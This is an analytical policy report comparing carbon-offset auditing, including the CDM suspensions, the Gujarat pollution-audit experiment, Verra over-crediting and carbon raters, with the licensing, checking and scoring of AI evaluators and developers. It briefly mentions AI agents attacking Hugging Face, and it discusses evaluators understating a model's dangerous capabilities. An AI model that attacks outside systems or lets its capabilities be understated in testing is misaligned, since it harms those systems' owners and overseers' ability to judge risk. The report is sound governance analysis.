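| DNV | F, because of its suspension | E+ |
| Bureau Veritas | F | F |

DNV's grade rose only because Schneider and Mohr stopped giving suspended firms an automatic F. The underlying scores of DNV and TÜV SÜD fell, while SGS's rose. Across all firms, the share of projects registered automatically fell from 41% to 36%, and the share rejected rose from 6% to 7%.

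About 80% of rejected projects had failed to demonstrate additionality. Many relied on a financial analysis meant to show they would be unprofitable without credits, and some of the assumptions were hard to believe. Several Chinese hydropower developers, for example, assumed that the grid would receive 20–25% less electricity than their plants generated.

The grades measure how often validators and the Board disagreed, which was not always the validator's fault. Schneider and Mohr acknowledge that the Board may have become stricter, and that it sometimes issued guidance only after a problem had come up. The grades also covered only projects that the Board had registered or rejected, so TÜV SÜD's withdrawn projects would not have lowered its grade, although they led inspectors to the most serious finding in any of the four cases.

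Bureau Veritas had the worst results in both years but was not suspended during this period. The Board renewed the firm's licence in all 15 sectors at the same meeting where it suspended TÜV SÜD. Spot-checks concentrated on a firm's procedures and staff, so a validator that did well on these could keep its licence even while the Board sent back most of its projects.

The Board tried to connect the two with a formula. It gave each problem in a project a weight from 1 to 5, added the weights and divided by the number of requests the firm had filed. Under the CDM Executive Board's *Fifty-third meeting Report* (2010), a firm that scored 0.5 on registration requests had to investigate its own failings, and a score of 3.0 led to a proposal for a spot-check. Schneider and Mohr objected that a firm could get additionality wrong in 60% of its projects before reaching the higher threshold (0.6 × 5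 = 3.0).

### The proposal to let the Board hire validators

In December 2008, the countries in the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that created the CDM, asked the Board how to make validators more independent. The original rules allowed a validator to help develop or finance CDM projects as long as it managed the conflict of interest. In its reply, the CDM Accreditation Panel (2009) considered banning validators and their sister companies from all other work. It concluded that a ban would remove the risk of such conflicts but could drive experienced firms out of the market.

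The panel also considered having the Board hire validators instead of the developers. It accepted that this would eliminate the temptation to please a client, but raised several practical objections:

- Validators could not plan their staffing without knowing how much work they would get.
- The Board might unknowingly appoint a firm with a conflict of interest, and validators might dispute how it shared out the work.
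- It was unclear who would be liable if the Board rejected a project because of a validator's incompetence.
- Somebody would have to organise the system and decide how to pay the firms.

These drawbacks are real, but most look manageable. Validators could declare their conflicts before each appointment, and developers could pay a standard fee into a common fund. Public bodies can hire verifiers, as China's provinces do for the national carbon market. The panel nevertheless recommended keeping the existing system and relying on better accreditation.

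The Board adopted the panel's narrower proposals in October 2009, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Fiftieth meeting Report* (2009). It agreed to rewrite the accreditation standard, publish separate guidance on impartiality, and stop validators from checking a client's projects if they or a related company had done almost any other kind of work for that client. A revised standard followed in September 2010, when the Board also asked for comments on making validators liable for excess credits, which would have given them a financial reason to be strict even with clients who paid them.

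### What suspension achieved

The firms took suspension seriously. DNV and SGS corrected their faults in about half the time allowed, and SGS had started before the Board ruled. Better staff and internal reviews were also useful, because a validator has to know hydropower to question an assumption that a fifth of a plant's electricity will never reach the grid.

It is much less clear that the suspensions led to better credits. The 2010 rating shows no overall improvement, but it is a poor test because it includes projects submitted before any of the suspensions and ends when TÜV SÜD's suspension began. A fair test would compare the additionality of projects that the same firm validated before and after its suspension, adjusting for changes in project type. The Board's decisions would not be enough to judge additionality, since the validator and the Board could both approve a project that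 was not additional.

There is also little reason to expect that new forms and staff rules would have solved the problem at TÜV SÜD. The firm had doubts about additionality and approved the projects anyway, so at least some of its staff were competent enough to see the weakness. An expert with ten years' experience might face the same pressure from clients as one with three months'. Changing who hired the validator would have addressed that pressure more directly, but it would not have made it easier to judge what would have happened without the project.

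The penalty also fell partly on developers who had done nothing wrong. The Board received 718 requests for registration in the year to October 2009. If a firm with half of this work were barred from filing requests for 11 weeks, about 76 projects would be delayed (718 ÷ 52 × 0.5 × 11 ≈ 76). The firm's staff could keep working on them during the suspension, so most would not have to start again.

At the end of 2008, some sectors had three or fewer accredited firms, and the panel noted that the shortage was causing significant delays. The Board then simplified its accreditation procedure, and by October 2009 there were 27 validators. The panel thought the scheme could now lose one or two and still leave developers enough choice. That was probably too optimistic, because accrediting more firms did not ensure that they had enough qualified staff. In 2011 the CDM Accreditation Panel was still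 looking for ways to relieve a shortage of people qualified for complex projects.

### Suspending an AI evaluator

A regulator that licensed AI evaluators would need to decide what triggers a spot-check. The CDM's formula worked with hundreds of projects, but an AI evaluator with three clients, reporting on each every six months, would produce only six reports a year. An average over six reports would reveal very little, so one suspicious event should be enough to trigger a check.

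The SGS and TÜV SÜD cases suggest two such events: reports that contradict each other, and assessments that an evaluator abandons without a good explanation. A third would be a large difference between evaluators' results. If an evaluator accepts a developer's score of four in the hypothetical cyber evaluation, below the threshold of six, and another team later scores nine with the same model and tools, the regulator should find out why. It should also check some evaluators at random, since a developer is unlikely to complain about one that is too lenient.

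Inspectors should repeat some of the evaluator's tests as well as reading its files. They should also compare its working notes with its published opinion, because that would reveal a problem like TÜV SÜD's. For example, an evaluator might note that a hacking tool kept crashing but still endorse the model's low score.

Suspending a dominant evaluator could delay several developers' releases at once, and those developers would all press the regulator to end the suspension quickly. A partial suspension would reduce the disruption. For example, an evaluator with weak biology staff could continue running cyber tests, much as KEMCO was still allowed to work in three sectors. A suspended evaluator could also finish tests already under way, provided another firm repeated a sample of them and signed the report.

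The replacement firm would need secure access to the model and an agreement with the developer, and negotiating these after a suspension could take longer than the tests. Each developer should therefore arrange a reserve evaluator in advance. In 2009 the Accreditation Panel made a similar suggestion, that the Board hire a second validator to finish a suspended firm's work, but the Board did not include it in the measures it adopted that October.

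Under the FRONTIER Act, the US licensing bill, developers' duty to use a licensed verifier could begin when only one firm has a licence. Suspending that firm would leave developers unable to comply, so the regulator could not credibly threaten to do it. Government evaluators could stand in until a second firm is ready.

The regulator would also have to decide what to do about models already on the market with the suspended evaluator's approval. The CDM allowed requests filed before a suspension to proceed, but an AI model released after a careless test could do harm while the evaluator corrected its procedures. Another evaluator should recheck the suspended evaluator's most recent reports, starting with models that scored just below a threshold.

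## What the evidence shows when companies choose and pay their auditors

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), project developers always hired their own validators. A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had someone other than the audited company choose its pollution auditor. The experiment also changed how auditors were paid and checked, and false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Carbon offsets provide less evidence about the effects of payment. Researchers have found very large over-crediting, but much of it comes from baselines that even an honest auditor could not have checked.

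### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat have needed a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. Plants originally hired and paid their own auditors, under rules that looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, whereas in Europe only the lead auditor has to change.

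Low prices suggested that many audits were a sham. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800), but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and some auditors would sell a report for 10,000, which was too little to cover all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The old rules continued to apply to 240 plants, and the other 233 came under new ones for two years:

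1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

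Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the share of readings that met the legal limits in each group.

| Group | According to the auditors | According to the repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

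The gap was widest for dust and soot from boiler chimneys. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% were actually in that range. Some of the others were much cleaner than the auditors had reported, which suggests that auditors often wrote down a safe figure to avoid measuring.

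Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported dust levels just below the limit at 39% of plants, while repeat measurements found such levels at 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out that the results were mainly due to better auditors volunteering for the new system.

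Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

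The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. An honest report put these plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the fall in pollution is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules strongly influenced the estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

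### Ninety-five over-credited offset projects

In the voluntary carbon market, companies buy offset credits without being legally required to. Registries write the rules for each type of project and issue the credits. Project developers choose and pay an auditor from the registry's approved list.

Giles and Coglianese (2025), in the *Science* editorial *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, argue that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit cannot guarantee that credits are real. Cynthia Giles used to run enforcement at EPA, and Cary Coglianese is a law professor. For a longer report behind the editorial, they examined 95 forest, rice and cookstove projects registered with Verra, the largest registry. The registry or peer-reviewed research had already identified all 95 as seriously over-credited. They found that 21 of the 33 auditors on Verra's list had taken part in at least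 one of the projects' 305 audits. The 33 were those still active in December 2024, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025).

Verra replied that the researchers had picked, from the 2,485 projects on its register, ones they knew to be over-credited. It also objected that the failures had different causes. US prosecutors have charged the former chief executive of the cookstove developer over an alleged fraud, and Verra argues that it is unfair to blame auditors for a developer's crime. Verra did find fault with auditors in the rice projects, and suspended four of them. Its initial review concluded that just four auditors had carried out most of the problematic validations.

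Giles and Coglianese replied that they had never presented the 95 projects as typical. They wanted to know whether a few bad firms or many firms had audited the worst projects, and they think the answer points to a problem with the system. They add that, whatever went wrong in each project, the credits were undeserved and auditors approved them. REDD-Monitor reprints the reply in *Caveat emptor*.

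Verra is right that a sample of known failures can't show how often auditors fail. The authors are right that the failures involved more than a handful of firms. But 21 of 33 is less striking than it sounds, because an auditor counts as involved after a single bad project. Suppose all auditors were equally careful and each let through 3.8% of projects, which is 95 out of 2,485. For an auditor that had validated 50 projects, the chance of at least one failure would be:

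1 − 0.962^50 = 86%

So the result would look much the same if most auditors did good work and occasionally slipped. It is also compatible with Verra's claim about the four auditors. Judging whether those four were unusually careless would require knowing how many projects each auditor had checked in total. If the four did most of the registry's validations, they would account for most of the failures even if they were no more careless than the others.

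The study also can't isolate the effect of payment, because developers pay every auditor in this market, leaving no comparison group. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles calls the result "evidence of a structural problem". She and Coglianese write more cautiously in their reply that the data are "consistent" with such a problem, and that wording is better. Their argument about payment rests mainly on experiments and on research into other kinds of audit.

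The auditors' trade association made a different objection, that an auditor's job is to check whether a project follows the registry's rules, while the registry is responsible for the credits. Giles and Coglianese reply that registries and developers advertise auditors to buyers as the guarantee that credits are real. If the association's description is accurate, an auditor can do its job perfectly and still approve credits that represent no emissions reduction.

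### How generous baselines create credits

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had received credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. It estimates that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions, but the share varied widely.

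| Type of project | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial greenhouse gas | 16% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying HFC-23, another industrial gas | 68% |

These figures cover only rigorously studied projects, which may not be typical. They also come from past credits, so they don't measure how well the latest rules work.

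For forests, the baseline is a forecast of how many trees people would have cut down without the project. CarbonPlan's *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting* cites three papers by Thales West and colleagues, including one in *Science* in 2023, as evidence that developers assumed unrealistic rates of deforestation. According to Verra, a study by West's group alleges that only 10% of its forest credits were real. Verra disputes this and says its own technical review found serious flaws in the study's method. West is also one of Probst's co-authors, so the 10% and 25% estimates are not fully independent.

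An invented example shows how the forecast affects the credits. A developer protects 100,000 hectares of forest, and each hectare would release 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide if cleared. Satellite images show that people cleared 400 hectares during the year despite the project:

credits = (hectares expected to be cleared − 400) × 400

To estimate the expected clearing, the developer looks at deforestation in a similar area nearby. Suppose three areas satisfy the registry's rules.

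| Comparison area | Yearly deforestation | Expected clearing | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 500 hectares | 40,000 |
| B | 0.9% | 900 hectares | 200,000 |
| C | 1.5% | 1,500 hectares | 440,000 |

If area A is the fairest comparison but the developer chooses C, the baseline is three times as high as it should be and the project earns eleven times as many credits as it should, so only 9% of them are real. Even a baseline 10% too high, at 550 hectares, would raise the credits by half. At a power station, by contrast, a 10% error in the gas reading changes the emissions figure by 10%.

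The auditor can check the satellite images, the size of the forest and the arithmetic, and find them all correct. It can question the choice of C but can't prove it wrong. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles says that Kariba, a real forest project, received as much as 30 times the credits it deserved, though four auditors approved it.

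### Payment and judgement

These cases involve two separate problems. An auditor may want to please the company that pays it, and the auditor may have to judge something that nobody can observe.

Payment alone can't explain the figures collected by Probst and colleagues. Developers hired the auditors in both the CDM and the voluntary market, yet the share of credited emission reductions that were real ranged from nothing detectable to 68%. The researchers blame flawed rules, unrealistic assumptions and credits that attract developers whose projects would have gone ahead anyway. An auditor who only checks compliance could object to some of the assumptions, but not to the rules. Good metering doesn't solve the problem either, because a meter can measure a wind farm's output but not whether the developer would have built it without credits.

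| | Records or measurements can settle the question | Nobody can observe the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays the auditor | EU emissions trading, Gujarat's old rules | Voluntary offsets, the CDM |
| Someone else assigns and pays the auditor | Gujarat's new rules | The CDM's advisers considered this but advised against it |

The two problems make each other worse. Coglianese describes experiments in which auditors favoured a client merely because researchers had told them they worked for it, even though nobody was paying them for the result. A vague question leaves more room for this unconscious bias than a meter reading does.

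Requiring auditors to explain their reasoning is an obvious remedy for bias, but it may even backfire. In another experiment that Giles recounts, researchers had financial auditors do this before a small board, hoping to make them more impartial, but the auditors defended their client's position more firmly.

The Gujarat results can't show how much of the offset problem is unconscious. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, and the audit firms reported more honestly as soon as their incentives changed. Someone who sincerely believes that area C is the best comparison might not respond to a bonus the same way.

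Companies in Europe's emissions trading system choose and pay the auditors who check their emissions, but the auditors need little judgement, since a power station's emissions follow from records of the fuel it burned. However, auditors under Gujarat's old rules also dealt with measurable pollution, and they still misreported it. Measurement protects against a lenient auditor only if somebody else can and does check the result. In Gujarat, nobody routinely repeated the auditors' measurements, and the regulator gave their reports little more than a formal review. A false reading was also hard to disprove later, because the smoke and waste water had gone.

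A European verifier can't invent a figure as easily, because someone could later check it against the gas supplier's invoices and the verifier's own files. That is good reason to expect fewer false reports than in Gujarat, but measuring how many remain would require repeat checks on a random sample of plants.

### What each remedy can do

Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so the 80% fall in false compliance can't be credited to any one of them. They argue that the parts depend on each other:

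- **Assignment** stops a plant from looking for a lenient auditor. On its own it would not stop an auditor from saving money by skipping the measurements.
- **A central fund** means the auditor earns the same whatever it reports. If plants could still choose their auditor, though, a reputation for leniency would bring in more work.
- **Repeat checks** can catch false readings. But if the plant also did the hiring, an auditor might decide that keeping its client was worth the risk.

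Some separate evidence supports repeat checks. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules when one of their clients' plants had recently been re-measured, presumably because they realised they could be caught there too. The researchers treat this finding as tentative.

The evidence for accuracy bonuses is somewhat stronger. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, but when the bonuses began, it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The timing fits an effect of the bonuses well, but they started at the same time for everyone under the new rules, so something else that changed that season might explain the rise.

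The system seems affordable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive.

According to 3ie, a funder of the study, Gujarat's regulator approved changes to the audit scheme in 2012, and the revised scheme followed in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants across the state, so neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors can influence the match. Each plant pays a fixed price. The experiment lasted only two years, and its designers warned that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors, so the regulator would have to check the repeat measurements too.

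Verra defends payment by developers by pointing out that companies pay for their own financial audits and food safety inspections, and by asking who else would pay. It also thinks offset projects differ too much for a standard fee. But companies can bear the cost without controlling who gets the money, as plants in Gujarat do. A fund could also allow for differences between projects by paying auditors by the day, with more days for complicated projects. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years.

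The fund should not belong to the registry, however, because registries earn more when they issue more credits. A public body could run it and charge developers a fee that doesn't depend on how many credits they receive.

Offset auditors would face less pressure to approve credits if they were assigned to projects. Giles argues that a firm that refused most of a project's credits would probably never find another client. The forest developer in the example couldn't punish an assigned auditor for rejecting area C. But a second auditor might defend area C in good faith, and repeating the measurements couldn't settle the dispute. The registry could avoid such disputes by publishing a single deforestation rate for the whole region, so that neither the developer nor the auditor had to choose one. That rate might also be wrong, but the developer couldn't have picked it to earn more credits.

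Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the offset studies tested liability, which would make auditors pay for the errors they miss. Liability would be easiest to apply to emissions. If a verifier overlooked 2,000 tonnes of gas at the power station, the missing 5,376 tonnes of carbon dioxide would be worth about €422,000 at the July 2026 allowance price, and the gas invoices would prove the mistake. In the forest example, a court would first have to decide which comparison area was right. Liability therefore looks weakest in the offset market, where over-crediting has been worst.

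### How AI evaluators are chosen and paid

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, but payment arrangements vary. For example, OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, while Anthropic planned to pay Accenture directly.

An evaluator that takes no fee can't lose one by publishing an unwelcome finding, but it still needs the developer's permission to do the work. If it relies on access to unreleased models for its research and its appeal to donors, losing that access could hurt it as much as losing a contract. The developer could invite a different evaluator next time, much as a Gujarat plant could change auditors under the old rules.

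Unpaid evaluators can also lack the resources to do the whole job. In Gujarat, companies paid less for audits than the required measurements cost, so auditors left measurements out. The hypothetical cyber evaluation from earlier sections requires two engineers for four weeks. A non-profit that can afford only one week may report a low score because it ran out of time, even if it has no wish to please the developer.

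The FRONTIER Act would ban result-dependent fees for compliance auditors, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators' funding to continue after unflattering findings. A regulator could combine these ideas with the Gujarat system. Each developer would pay a fixed amount into a public fund, and the regulator would draw an evaluator at random from those with the right skills and no ties to that developer. The fund would pay for the full four weeks. A second team would then repeat one evaluation in five, chosen at random after the first team had reported. For an evaluator that writes six reports a year, the chance of at least one repeat in that year would be:

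1 − 0.8^6 = 74%

Repeat checks could work better for AI than they did in Gujarat in one respect. The colleges had to return within days, before the pollution changed, but a developer can store the exact version of a model and let the second team test it months later.

Accuracy bonuses would need more care in AI evaluation than in Gujarat, where the repeat measurement gave a reasonable estimate of the right answer. If two teams each get a model to break into four networks, the model may still be capable of breaking into six. A bonus for matching the second team would therefore reward teams for stopping at the same point. It would be better to pay the first team in full only if the second team, given the same time and tools, could not get the model to break into any more networks. That would give evaluators a reason to keep trying after they had found a result the developer liked.

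## Ratings and quality labels added on top of verified credits

Auditors had approved all the over-credited projects in the previous section, so buyers couldn't rely on verification to tell a sound credit from a worthless one. Since 2020, several companies have sold buyers their own grades for credits, and an industry-backed council has begun to label the crediting methods it trusts. The grades show differences in quality that a pass doesn't show, but raters can disagree widely, and they rely heavily on what project developers disclose. Public scorecards of AI developers also rely heavily on what those developers disclose.

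### Why buyers wanted a second opinion

Every credit a registry issues represents one tonne, whatever the project behind it, and few buyers have the expertise to judge a deforestation baseline themselves. BeZero Carbon and Sylvera started in 2020 to make such judgments for them, and Calyx Global followed in 2021.

The need for ratings and quality labels became obvious in January 2023, when the Guardian reported that over 90% of Verra's rainforest credits probably represented no real reductions. *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025) reports that voluntary credit sales fell from $1.9 billion in 2022 to $723 million in 2023, partly because buyers were waiting for better guidance on quality.

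### How a rater grades a project

Wawrzynowicz, Krey and Samaniego (2023), in *Assessing and comparing carbon credit rating agencies*, studied BeZero, Calyx, Sylvera and a much smaller firm, Renoster. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch paid for the study. All four raters consider broadly the same questions:

- Would the project have gone ahead without income from credits?
- Is the baseline too high?
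- Did the project cause leakage, for example by pushing loggers into a neighbouring forest?
- Could a fire or later clearing release the stored carbon?

Raters read a project's documents and add evidence of their own, such as satellite data. For projects that protect forests, all four raters update the baseline as new deforestation data come in, which most crediting programmes don't require.

This lets a rater challenge something an auditor may have to accept. In the forest example from the previous section, the auditor could confirm that comparison area C met the registry's rules and approve 440,000 credits. A rater that considered area A fairer would count only 40,000 of them as real. Renoster gives its rating as a ratio, which here would be 40,000 ÷ 440,000, or 0.09.

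BeZero and Sylvera rate the likelihood that a credit represents a full tonne on an eight-grade scale from AAA to D. Calyx used ten grades in 2023, from A+ to E, but has used a scale from AAA to D since January 2025, according to Calyx Global's *ICVCM CCP-label tracker* (2024). BeZero Carbon told the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission that carbon quality is "probabilistic, not binary", whereas an auditor either approves the credits or doesn't.

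BeZero and Sylvera also review each of their ratings at least once a year, and sooner after an event such as a forest fire.

Rating agencies earn their income mainly from subscriptions. Their main customers are credit traders, online marketplaces and companies' sustainability departments. Calyx and Sylvera told Wawrzynowicz and colleagues that they took no payments from project developers, and BeZero said it received no financial benefit linked to a rating. A developer therefore can't punish a harsh rater by hiring another, as it can with an auditor.

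### Different grades for the same project

Wawrzynowicz and colleagues found six projects that at least three of the raters had graded by June 2023. The table shows the three projects whose grades they described in most detail.

| Project | BeZero (AAA to D) | Calyx (A to E) | Sylvera (Tier 1 to Tier 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecomapua, Brazil | C | D | Tier 1 |
| Keo Seima, Cambodia | A | E | Tier 1, under review |
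| Mai Ndombe, Democratic Republic of the Congo | B | E | Tier 2, under review |

Sylvera put Ecomapua in its top tier, while BeZero and Calyx gave it their second-lowest grade. BeZero and Sylvera rated Keo Seima favourably, but Calyx gave it its lowest grade. The ratings were closer on the remaining projects, and all three raters gave low grades to at least two of them.

Six projects are too few to calculate a meaningful rate of agreement. The public grades were also coarser than those subscribers saw, because the marketplace that displayed them had reduced Calyx's ten grades to five and Sylvera's eight to three. Trellis' *Top carbon credit rating agencies are often inconsistent and inaccurate, watchdog claims* reports that Sylvera pointed out it was only three years old.

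Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records offer a larger comparison. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon that found average correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between pairs of ESG raters, where 1 would mean that their scores rose and fell together perfectly. Differences in how the raters measured the same things accounted for 56% of the divergence. Carbon raters answer a narrower question, so they might agree more, but they also have to judge a baseline that nobody can observe.

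Some disagreements come from how raters combine their findings. Suppose all four decide that a project would clearly have gone ahead without credits. Under their 2023 rules, Renoster would score it zero and Calyx would give it the lowest grade. BeZero could still award up to BB, the fifth of its eight grades, though most such projects got B or C. Calyx Global (2026) also explains that how a rater groups and scores risks can change the overall result. The letter grades alone don't show whether two raters disagree about the project itself or only about how to score it.

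Letter grades can also mislead because the same letter can rank differently at different agencies. In 2023, a B was the fourth-highest of Calyx's ten grades but the sixth-highest of BeZero's eight. Carbon Market Watch's *Rating the Raters* (2023) says that conflicting assessments routinely confused the market.

### Whether prices follow ratings

Companies that rate carbon credits report that higher-rated credits sell for more. Melloni's *Ratings and price volatility*, published by BeZero, reports a 40% price premium for each step up BeZero's scale in 2024. If a BB credit cost $5, an AA credit, three steps higher, would cost about $13.70 (5 × 1.4³). Prices of credits rated BB or lower were also about a third more volatile than prices of credits rated BBB or higher. MSCI's *2025 State of Integrity in the Global Carbon Credit Market* (2025) finds that higher-rated credits typically cost more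 than lower-rated credits from comparable projects. Both companies sell ratings, so they have an interest in showing that ratings matter.

Academic research is less encouraging. *The Market for Voluntary Carbon Offsets* uses a large dealer's records of over 7,200 trades between 2018 and 2024. According to MIT Sloan's *Carbon credit prices driven more by buyer identity than climate impact* (2026), the buyer's identity explained 62% of the variation in price. Independent assessors rated forest protection and cookstove credits poorly, yet these cost two to more than four times as much as credits from more reliable waste management or industrial efficiency projects. Companies with public climate pledges paid no more than others.

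These findings can be reconciled. A buyer who wants a forest credit may pay more for a highly rated one, yet never consider a better landfill credit because landfill projects make a less appealing story. Much of the dealer's data also predates BeZero's ratings, which began in 2022. Ratings seem to help buyers choose between similar projects, but there is little sign that they have shifted spending towards the most reliable types of project.

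### The Core Carbon Principles

The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) uses a single label instead of grades. The Council was set up in 2021 and grew out of an industry task force that wanted to expand the market. Its standard, the Core Carbon Principles, covers matters such as additionality, measurement and verification.

Before a credit can carry the label, the Council must approve first the crediting programme, such as Verra's, and then the method used to calculate the credits. It can approve a method outright, approve it subject to changes, or refuse it.

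The Council had approved seven programmes and 36 methods by December 2025, according to ICVCM's *Impact Report 2025* (2025). One was a new Verra method for efficient cookstoves. Verra (2026) issued its first labelled credits under this method in February 2026, to a project in Nigeria. In August 2024 the Council had rejected existing renewable energy methods because their additionality tests were too weak. That decision is consistent with Probst and colleagues' finding of no significant reductions from wind projects. In May 2026 the Council approved another programme and one more method, rejected two methods, and found that two others could pass with changes, according to Carbon Pulse's *ICVCM approves Qatar-based standard body for CCP label* (2026).

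The label still covers a small part of the market. The Council's chief executive, Amy Merrill, put its share at 13% or more of newly issued credits in 2026, according to *CCP-Labelled Carbon Credits Jump to 13% as Buyers Willing to Pay More*. In *Core Carbon Principles at the heart of market transformation*, the Council claims a price premium for labelled credits averaging up to 25%.

The Council's most disputed decision was its approval in November 2024 of three methods for protecting forests, two of them Verra's. Two members of its expert panel resigned. Ostfeld also objects that the Council's board includes people with ties to fossil fuel companies and major offset buyers, and that developers still pay the auditors of labelled projects.

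The Council maintains that the methods it has approved meet its "rigorous requirements", and there is some independent support for this. Haya and colleagues, whom Ostfeld cites, had criticised Verra's older forest methods but agreed that its 2023 replacement calculated baselines better. However, they thought it still underestimated the risk that the forest would later be lost, and ignored leakage into other countries.

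Haya and colleagues also blamed the worst over-crediting more on how developers applied the old rules and how auditors checked them than on the wording of the rules. This seriously limits the label, because the Council neither licenses nor monitors auditors. A careless developer and a careful one can use the same approved method and get the same label, but a rating of each project could distinguish them.

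### What a second layer can see

A rater can bring in new evidence when outsiders can observe a project's effects, such as cleared forest in a satellite image. Cookstove projects have fewer observable effects, because satellite images don't show how many meals a household cooks on its new stove. If a developer falsified its household data, as US prosecutors allege happened at C-Quest Capital, a rater that relied on the same data would probably repeat the error.

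Outsiders often lack even the developer's figures. Ostfeld cites a study that found forest projects' published documents frequently left out key inputs to the carbon calculations. Registries did not require developers to release enough data for others to reproduce the number of credits. BeZero won't rate a project without sufficient public information, which gives developers a reason to publish it.

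Wawrzynowicz and colleagues found no conflict of interest at any of the four raters in public information. But payment by buyers carries its own risks, because traders are among the raters' main customers, and a trader that holds a large stock of credits loses money when a rater downgrades them. Project developers also sit on the committee that reviews Sylvera's rating rules. Wawrzynowicz and colleagues count this outside review as a strength, but it gives developers some influence over how Sylvera rates their projects. The researchers want oversight modelled on the rules for financial rating agencies.

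The pressure could grow as ratings become more important to sellers. S&P Global's *Ratings agencies' roles in carbon removal technologies growing; shaping demand, pricing* (2025) reported that market participants saw a high rating as a prerequisite. If developers began paying for ratings to attract buyers, raters would face much the same temptation as auditors.

### Scorecards of AI developers

The closest AI equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies twice a year. The summer edition uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the areas they know. They decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades for each area, then averages the area scores.

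| Company | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Existential safety means a company's preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Because the index averages grades, a company can offset a poor grade in existential safety by publishing more information. Calyx caps a project's rating at its additionality score. If the index similarly capped each company's overall grade at its existential safety grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether reviewers agreed on a C or were split between As and Fs.

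The reviewers see less than a carbon rater, partly because satellite images can't show how hard a developer tried to elicit a dangerous ability. They work from company documents, research, news reports, public benchmark results and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little.

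The index grades a whole company, whereas a carbon rating applies to one project, and often only to the credits from a single year. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's grade doesn't reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The grades also partly reflect cooperation and policy views, because two of the indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

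Other scorecards partly overlap with the Future of Life Institute's. SaferAI, a non-profit, ranks companies' safety frameworks, and Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch assesses their work on catastrophic risks. The Institute draws on material from both, so agreement among the three would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent raters.

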